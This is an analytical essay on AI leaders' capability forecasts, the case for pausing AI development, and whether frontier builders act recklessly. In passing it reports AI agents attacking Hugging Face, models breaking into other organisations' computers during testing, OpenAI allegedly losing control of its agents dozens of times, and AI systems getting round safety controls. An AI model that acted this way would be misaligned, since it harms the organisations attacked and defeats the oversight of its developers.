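| January 2026 | AI handles most software engineering | January 2027 | Not yet due | Open |

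Dario Amodei's forecast about code became the most famous. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do and whether its design was secure. A photo caption in an article by Fore (2025), *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, omits the "may" and reports him as saying that AI will be writing all code in a year's time.

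Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research seven months after the forecast, charitably assumes that he meant Anthropic's own. Even so, it estimates that AI wrote closer to 50% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebases, with a minority of teams at around 90%. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, according to Fortune (2026). Cherny has a product to sell, but if he is right, Amodei's forecast came true in seven to ten months rather than three to six.

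Other companies were slower. Google put AI's share of its new code at 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In a survey by the software company Sonar, people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their 2025 code. The two figures measure different things, and nobody has a number for the whole industry. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of proposed changes in March 2026 and over 40% in September (EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026)). A year and a half after the forecast, AI was probably writing well under 90% of the world's code, though the share was rising fast. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), whose author had saved the prediction for a year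 expecting to laugh at it, concluded that Amodei had mainly oversimplified.

Redwood Research was less bothered by the missed date than by what Amodei said afterwards. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and he narrowed this to "many teams" only when Benioff pressed him. It is hard to learn from an executive's predictions if he won't admit when one has missed. Redwood Research also guessed that engineers with AI writing 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. So even if the forecast had come true on time, it would have been little evidence of how near AGI was.

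Amodei's forecast about dangerous capabilities did better. He said in March 2025 that Anthropic might reach ASL-3 that year. At that level on Anthropic's own scale, a model could help an unskilled person do things with chemical, biological or radiological weapons that would otherwise take a PhD. In May the company released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, saying that it couldn't rule out the need for them. But Anthropic both made this forecast and decided whether it had come true.

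Statements such as "as early as 2026" and "coming into view" are too vague to score. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years models would be earning billions and helping people write code. If so, they were right, but he was describing the prediction after it had come true.

He made a much more precise forecast at the same event. He expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or maybe four years, with a confidence of "maybe 70 or 80 percent". That gives a window from March 2027 to March 2029, and at that confidence two or three in ten such forecasts should fail. If he is as over-optimistic here as he was about Anthropic's code, and everything takes twice as long as he expects, the window runs from 2029 to 2033. One late forecast is weak evidence for that correction, but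 even the later window leaves little time to negotiate a treaty.

### Forecasters outside the companies

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario, publishes dated forecasts and revises them several times a year. Its staff don't sell AI, but they aren't neutral, since they campaign for a slowdown.

Their forecasts changed considerably in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he thought it as likely as not to happen by then. Automated coding here means that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. By August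 his median was November 2027, compared with January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

One method in the August update can be done by hand. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put this at 2, guessed that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and assumed that automated coding corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts automated coding in May 2028.

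The starting point is disputed. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment with developers, although it thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, the excess over 1 has to grow 95-fold, which moves the predicted date a year later, to May 2029. If the uplift really is 2 but the excess doubles every ten months, the date moves to early 2030. So the growth rate matters at least as much as the starting point, and the evidence for it comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's own employees estimated how much AI was helping them.

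Then in November the group abandoned its summer dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. This milestone is harder than automated coding, so Lifland had brought his expectations forward by at least two years in under three months. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

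These dates are earlier than Hassabis's. Someone who dismisses him as a salesman and relies on the AI Futures Project instead gets a more urgent forecast, so the urgency doesn't depend on his word.

#### The report behind the November dates

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the numbers. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. News coverage simplified these findings. For example,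 Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says the company is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, and its opening summary doesn't mention well-specified tasks.

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Their own models had badly underestimated this. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive. Accepting the figures anyway shows that they change their minds when the evidence goes against them, which Redwood Research could not say of Amodei. But the error also shows that their models aren't reliable enough for anyone to put much trust in the particular month they predict.

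METR took no payment and formed its own judgement, but the main measurement uses Anthropic's version of a benchmark index. When METR included every developer's models, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore no longer have to rely on executives' claims about how fast AI is advancing, but they still have to trust METR's account of the evidence it saw.

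### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of researchers draw on far more people, most of whom have no AI company to promote. The main survey Alexander cites questioned 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in 2024. Alexander reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. These answers concern how dangerous AI might be and give no timeline.

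The same research group, AI Impacts, did ask for dates in an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers, conducted in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In aggregate, the researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the answer to the same question in 2022. But their 50% date for every human occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116. If machines could do every task better than people, every occupation ought to be automatable too, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and were reacting to the wording.

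A sceptic can fairly cite the researchers' 2047 forecast against the executives, but it is old. They made it before AI agents were writing much of anyone's code, and their forecast had moved more than a decade closer in the previous year.

### Fast progress, slow effects

Progress in 2026 is easiest to see where a computer can check the answer. AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics that year, and proof-checking software can check such proofs line by line. Software is similar, because a program either passes its tests or fails. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most useful for AI research are also improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

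In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. They disagree with the executives about what happens next, because they think the speed at which people and organisations change will set the pace of AI's effects. AI may find drugs faster, for example, but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where even electricity and the internet count as "normal".

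The record of Amodei's code forecast, which came true first at the company that makes the tool and much more slowly elsewhere, supports them. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found something similar in data from 718 firms. AI agents made programmers more productive, but the gain didn't fully show up in the software the firms produced, because colleagues had to review the extra code. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision.

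Kapoor and colleagues also argue, about AGI itself, that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verifiable answers, and they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. If research depends on choosing good questions, and AI improves much more slowly at that than at writing code, recursive self-improvement could come well after 2027. METR's estimate doesn't refute this, since it concerns well-specified tasks. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR has seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. The question is open, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test as models improve, which is the right way to settle it.

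Of their two arguments, the result on research papers bears more directly on a pause, because it challenges the claim that today's coding agents will lead to superintelligence. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that half of entry-level office jobs will vanish by a particular year, and it gives governments time to respond. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because the models that broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026 did so during testing, before any hospital or law firm had to reorganise itself around them.

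Kapoor and colleagues think some of the industry's harshest critics rely too heavily on slowing capabilities down because they share the executives' assumption that superintelligence would overcome every bottleneck. The researchers would put more effort into making society resilient. A campaigner can reply that building resilience takes time, which a slowdown would provide.

### Danger without a date

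Yudkowsky and Soares think executives' motives are irrelevant. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that AI will develop its own drives and goals, and that because developers can't reliably choose those goals, it will probably pursue ends nobody intended. A superintelligence would then have a motive and the means to kill us. They also say they advised Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI, and Amodei against scaling AI up.

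Their argument doesn't depend on an executive's word at any step, but it also doesn't establish when superintelligence could arrive. It would be just as sound, or unsound, if nobody could build superintelligence until 2100. The evidence that little time is left has to come from forecasts and measurements like METR's.

### Whether a pause needs short timelines

How short AGI timelines must be to justify urgency depends on which date sets the deadline. Some pause advocates say a treaty should be in place by the date when the chance of AGI reaches 10%, because waiting until the median date would leave a 50% chance that the treaty comes too late. People insure their houses against risks with a probability well below 10%.

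This changes the argument more than one might expect, because forecasters who disagree about the median can still agree about the early risk. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts for automated coding are a good example:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
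| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The 10% dates were within five months of each other, although the medians were more than two years apart and the 90% dates more than forty years apart. The survey by Grace and colleagues fits the same pattern. Its respondents gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but a 10% chance of it by 2027. A pause advocate who argues that AGI could arrive early can therefore cite the survey that sceptics prefer.

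A 10% chance of AGI implies a smaller chance of disaster, because AGI might not be disastrous. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within two years, and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone, should put the risk of extinction in that time at 1%, the same odds that Häggström's taxi driver offers at the drawbridge. Most people would think that risk worth a lot of trouble to avoid, but the case depends on multiplying two uncertain numbers, and a sceptic who makes each of them ten times smaller gets a risk of one in ten thousand.

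The 10% figures can also refer to a less capable AI than readers might assume. One well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines weakly general AI by a few tests, including a maths exam for school leavers and an old video game. A system might pass them all and still be useless for AI research, so a 10% chance of such a system is no reason to halt anything.

The early-arrival argument also strongly supports starting work on inspections and a treaty, which could take years and would cost little if AGI turned out to be far away. It gives weaker support to an immediate halt to training, which would start depriving people of medical and scientific advances at once. If AGI were twenty years off, governments might well give up on the halt long before it was needed. To justify a halt, an advocate needs either a shorter median forecast or evidence that present systems are already too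 dangerous to improve.

Campaigners who argue this way are making a claim much like Amodei's "as early as 2026", because neither forecast is proved wrong if AGI doesn't arrive by the date given. Suppose the chance of AGI were 10% in each year that it hadn't yet arrived. It would then have a 65% chance of arriving within ten years, but an advocate who raised the alarm every January would still look foolish in most of those years, and the public might stop listening after five alarms.

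## Recklessness: the charge and the builders' defences

Evidence that the executives believe their own warnings helps to clear them of hype, but it also supplies half of the case for recklessness. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template on which many American states have based their criminal laws, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause harm. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding person would do in his situation.

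The Code treats a person who is practically certain of causing the harm as acting knowingly, which is worse than recklessness. A person who should have noticed the risk but didn't is only negligent. A conviction would also require a particular offence, so the definition is useful here mainly because it separates two questions that critics tend to treat as one: whether the executives knew about the risk, and whether they had a good enough reason to take it.

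### What the executives' words prove

The executives' statements are strong evidence that they knew the risks. In January 2026 Amodei called misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlights a passage in the same essay where he lists AI companies among the dangers and admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one.

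Amodei (2026) was much more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay. He worried about a swarm of AI agents that behaved as badly as the ones that attacked Hugging Face that summer but were more capable. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He told every leading company, including his own, to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

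Oddly, under this definition, an executive who sincerely sees no danger, as LeCun does, could at most be negligent, while one who talks openly about the danger has already admitted to the awareness that recklessness requires. Executives who notice this might decide to say less, and quieter companies aren't necessarily safer.

The same statements don't settle whether the risk is justified. Hawaii copied the Code's approach, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's chief drafter on a surgeon who performs an operation he knows will very likely kill the patient. The surgeon isn't reckless if he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. The drafter admitted that nobody can state the final test without begging the question, and that jurors have to decide whether to condemn what the person did.

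A short timeline makes the charge more serious. If an executive believes that making superintelligence safe will take ten years of research and expects to build it in twenty, he can carry on and still have the safety work done in time. If he expects to build it in two, he is planning to finish eight years before the safety work is done. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" that something goes seriously wrong, so going ahead without that time means accepting a large risk that he believes is avoidable. He also writes that building AI "too fast is reckless", so he and his accusers disagree mainly about what speed is too fast.

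### The accusers

Stuart Russell has compared the companies' conduct to playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. David Krueger said outside San Francisco's City Hall in 2026 that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Both men object to the lack of consent as well as the danger, because the people who would die never agreed to the risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further. They think a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and an executive who agreed with them and built it anyway would be acting knowingly. But under the Code, culpability depends on the risks a person is aware of, and Amodei doesn't agree with their prediction. In his January essay, he says this kind of pessimism mistakes "a vague conceptual argument" for definitive proof. He can't claim that nobody warned him, though, because he was debating the subject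 with Yudkowsky in 2013.

In October 2026, a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI, a small group from the San Francisco Bay Area, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risks and call for an end to AI development. He gave up after 30 days without a reply, when his body "was beginning to shut down" (Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026)). Amodei had already acknowledged the risks many times, so they disagreed about whether to stop development. Hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind's London office that September asked for something easier to grant, a commitment from Hassabis to stop if the other major companies did.

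### The charge in court

Stop AI also tried to present the companies' own statements to a jury. On 22 February 2025, when the offices were closed for the weekend, members chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of them. One of the group's founders said through a bullhorn that OpenAI shouldn't exist if it was building "something that they admit could kill us all", according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

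Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. One of her reasons for the blockade was Altman's remark that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". Her lawyer planned a necessity defence, which excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm. In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre. Reichstadter said they wanted him to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity", which is close to the Code's wording. The court quashed the subpoena in December, but Gazetteer SF reports that Kaufmyn's lawyers hoped to issue it again.

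The jury convicted her in June 2026 of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, and she served a two-week sentence that August. The jurors did not accept that her fear justified breaking the law, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026). She said from jail, in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, that technology chief executives knew they were risking all of humanity and were "doing it anyway, because they don't care". Recklessness doesn't require indifference, and there is only weak evidence that Amodei in particular doesn't care.

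The verdict is very weak evidence about whether Altman is reckless. A juror could have thought he was endangering the world and still voted to convict, because a necessity defence in California requires the defendant to show, among other things, that she had no adequate legal alternative. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police had offered to let the protesters continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk.

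The necessity argument might also be used to excuse violence. Kaufmyn, who believes there is a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, responded by blocking the doors of an empty office, but others may be less restrained. In November 2025 Stop AI publicly warned that one of its founders had assaulted a fellow member and might get a weapon to use against employees of AI companies. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the protest groups faced questions about their own part in the climate of fear after someone attempted to firebomb Altman's home in April 2026. The risk of violence is a good reason for the accusers to take the charge of recklessness to legislators and civil courts, though it does not make the charge false.

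Civil courts have not been very receptive so far. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the federal judge barred Russell, an expert witness, from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios in front of the jury (NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026)).

Two lawsuits from November 2026 rely more on past events. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. It alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). Internal messages could show whether OpenAI overlooked the warnings, which would be negligent, or read them and carried on, which may be reckless.

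Four nonprofits filed the other, broader suit in San Francisco on 12 November. They want to freeze frontier development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Nagle, 2026, *Just the Docs*). Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence that AI systems get round safety controls credible but their claims about existential threats speculative.

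Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI in the United States, wants governments to make creating superintelligence a crime whatever the builder's reasons, just as a private company may not build a nuclear bomb. Courts would then have no need to decide whether building it was justified. Without such a law, the charge of recklessness depends on how good the builders' reasons are.

### "Others will build it anyway"

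Amodei wrote in January that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that, if one company doesn't build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". Anthropic has long used this argument to justify its existence. Lawfare quotes the company describing its strategy as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

This is a serious defence. If the danger would be the same without Anthropic, closing it would sacrifice a great deal of money and influence and protect nobody. But "nearly as fast" implies that abstaining would gain some time, and Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference. Even a few months might be worth having.

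Every company can also make the same excuse by pointing at the others. Altman and Amodei helped create the race they now describe as unstoppable. Altman helped found OpenAI so that Google wouldn't get to AGI first, and Amodei then left OpenAI to start a competitor.

Amodei also seems more confident about politics than he should be by his own standards. He criticises people who predict AI's behaviour from tidy theories, yet in the same essay he calls stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" and can't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop. It is also hard to predict what rival governments would do after a frightening accident. By September he wanted the United States to at least attempt coordination with authoritarian governments, so he evidently doesn't think such coordination is hopeless.

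### "A careful builder lowers the total risk"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks one company can make the whole industry safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt. It also attracts talented people who care about responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

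In the same essay he concedes the main objection. A company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether a careful company reduces the total risk therefore depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company never enters the race. If it does enter, its practices, and the rivals who copy them, cut this by a fifth, to 16%. But its entry also makes everyone hurry, and the lost time raises the risk by a quarter, back to 20%, which cancels the benefit. If the hurry raised the risk by only a tenth, the total would be 17.6%, and the company would have made the world safer.

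If careful practices cut the risk by a fraction *c* and the extra speed raises it by a fraction *s*, entry lowers the overall risk only when (1 − *c*)(1 + *s*) is less than 1.

| Cut in risk from careful practices | Increase from extra speed that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% |

A company that improves only its own models will probably be near the top of the table. If five companies each contribute 4 percentage points to the 20% risk, and a careful company replaces one of them and halves its share, the total falls to 18%, a cut of only a tenth. For the total to reach 16%, its rivals have to improve as well, so Amodei's defence depends heavily on the Race to the Top being real. His story about recruits is some evidence for it, but he is judging the effects of his own company.

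Nobody has good measurements of either effect. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, but that doesn't show how much Anthropic sped up its rivals. If an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei thinks, losing a year or two to competition should greatly increase it. By that reasoning, the extra speed could easily cancel a 20% cut. Bengio's advice to employees makes sense if he thinks something like this has happened. A researcher who stays because she believes the careful company is a net benefit could be making a reasonable bet, but the company could still do more harm than good even if every safety measure she works on succeeds.

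### "The benefits are enormous"

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about the cures, abandoning AI would leave many people to die of illnesses it could have cured.

The Code's surgeon is a fair comparison for someone who is already dying, because a risky treatment may be the patient's only hope, and most patients can refuse it. But a healthy child would probably live for decades without superintelligence, and nobody has asked for the child's consent.

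The benefits are also a much better argument against giving up AI for ever than against a short delay. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A two-year delay would then mean 60 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so on average the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. This counts only people alive today, and including future generations would make the case for delay far stronger.

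On these figures, someone who thinks the risk of extinction is one in a thousand should reject the delay, because even removing the entire risk wouldn't be worth 60 million lives. Someone who thinks two years of safety work would cut the risk by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, should accept it. Amodei's "greatly reduce" suggests that he would expect a larger cut. His defence of the benefits is therefore compatible with slowing down, and he draws the same conclusion.

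### "Risk is not a roll of the dice"

Amodei wrote in November that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks people are fundamentally wrong when they imagine, as they sometimes do, that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. With the right choices, he says, people can make the risks very small.

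He is right that a figure such as 10% or 20% is misleading if people treat it as fixed. But this is a strange defence against a charge of recklessness, because the more control the executives have over the risk, the more responsible they are for whatever risk remains. A driver speeding on an icy road, for example, can't excuse himself by pointing out that accidents depend on how people drive.

Their control is also limited. No company controls its competitors' choices, and in January Amodei described training an AI system as "more an art than a science". He also noted that models can behave differently in different circumstances, so a dangerous fault might not appear in testing. Even a well-meaning developer may be unable to tell which choice is right. The outcome may still feel like a roll of the dice to people outside the companies, who have no say in how anyone trains a model.

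Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a demanding standard for stopping. The surgeon in the Code's example needs a reason to think that operating is the patient's best chance, and he couldn't justify it just by saying he isn't yet convinced the operation is impossible.

### Why not in 2023?

Critics might ask why Amodei now wants to slow down when he didn't support the 2023 pause. He answers in his September essay that the proposal made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception or hacking, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into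 what can go wrong.

This is partly right, as a simple timeline shows. Suppose truly dangerous models arrive three years after the first models worth studying. A six-month pause before either exists delays both by six months, so researchers still have only three years to study the earlier models. If the pause comes between the two, they have three and a half.

This reasoning works for experiments on models, but legislators could have used the time in 2023 to write laws, and diplomats could have started on the inspections that a later agreement would need. Anthropic itself pointed out in June 2026 that such arrangements had taken decades for other technologies.

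His answer does fit the Code, which judges people by the circumstances they knew about when they acted. Building at full speed might have been defensible in 2023 and reckless in 2026, after the models had begun attacking other companies and AI had begun speeding up its own development. An executive who accepts Amodei's account of that summer can no longer argue that extra time would be useless.

### "We cannot stop alone"

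More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which says that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording. Anthropic's June report argued that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one, according to a summary from Fudan University.

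"Much less" is still something, and companies can stop for a while. Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training, yet OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra six weeks after it revealed the attack. A long pause would be more damaging because investors, customers and researchers could move to a rival.

If competition is the obstacle, the executives should be willing to stop once everyone else does. Hassabis has come closest to saying he would. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing. "I think so," he replied, adding that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI drew near (*Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026)). The London hunger strikers had asked him for nearly the same thing, though his answer didn't commit Google DeepMind to anything.

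Altman has supported slowing down, telling reporters it was "in everyone's interest". He has also said the industry may have to pace development so society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. Neither remark is a promise to stop if others do.

In January Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did, but in November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. A verified worldwide pause would address only the first of these reasons, so competition is not his only reason for continuing.

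The competitive trap is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The figures below are invented scores for one of two identical companies, and higher scores are better.

| The company's choice | If its rival stops | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |
| Race and pay a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

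Without a penalty, a company scores higher by racing, whether its rival stops (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The rival faces the same scores, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by stopping. A government penalty of 2 on racing makes stopping the better choice in both cases, so neither company has to trust the other or act against its own interests.

"We cannot stop alone" can both excuse a company and support a pause. The excuse is that stopping alone would badly hurt the company and hardly reduce the danger, and a law that binds everyone removes that problem. An executive who relies on the excuse should welcome such a law unless he has another objection to it. If he lobbies against every binding rule while saying that competition leaves him no choice, he is helping to preserve the competitive pressure he blames, and his excuse becomes much weaker.

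Competition also doesn't excuse everything a company does. It might explain why OpenAI keeps training new models. But if California can prove that OpenAI missed warnings that its agents were escaping, competition would be a poor explanation, because a rival's progress doesn't stop a company from reading warnings.

The harder problem for pause advocates is that a government can impose penalties only where it has power. An American law could end the race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Chinese companies would be free to continue. Amodei proposes a partial answer in his January essay, which is to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips so that democratic countries gain a lead of a few years that they can "spend" on building more carefully. If American companies were a year ahead, a six-month halt for all of them would still leave them six months ahead. A permanent American ban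 would eventually use up any lead, so it depends far more on China's agreement than a short halt does.

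## Costly action as a test of sincerity

An executive who fears AI but thinks he would achieve little by stopping alone can still lobby for laws that would restrain his own company, let outsiders watch its work, move researchers from making models more capable to making them safer, and give up part of his lead. Someone who only wants to look responsible will prefer gestures that require little sacrifice, that he can take back, and that nobody can check. AI companies made moves of both kinds in 2026. Anthropic made most of them, so there is more evidence about Amodei than about Altman or Hassabis.

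### From June to November

On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission draft documents for a share offering. Days later it called for a mechanism that would let the leading laboratories slow down or stop together and verify that the others had done so. PauseAI treated this as a plea for a pause, but Anthropic didn't offer to stop alone. Some critics called the proposal cover for the share offering, according to The Executive Brief. Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor who has advised Meta, doubted that a pause could bind Chinese companies or open-source models. He suggested a narrower agreement to slow the release of models to consumers. That would not restrict the companies' internal research, which was what worried Anthropic.

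In July employees of the leading laboratories published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, but did not ask anyone to start slowing down. Over 1,100 people, including Amodei, had signed by 30 July, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), and the total later passed 1,200.

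On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and proposed three steps. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee, whatever its rivals did. This was the only step he promised to take alone. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, though parts of this would be legally difficult without government support. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

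Axios reported that Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day. Altman also confirmed that day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

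*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists the other measures. Anthropic had stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of the most senior. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones.

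In the same essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He announced only a delay to one training run at one company, while its other research continued.

### What the steps cost

As costly signals, the year's steps vary a great deal.

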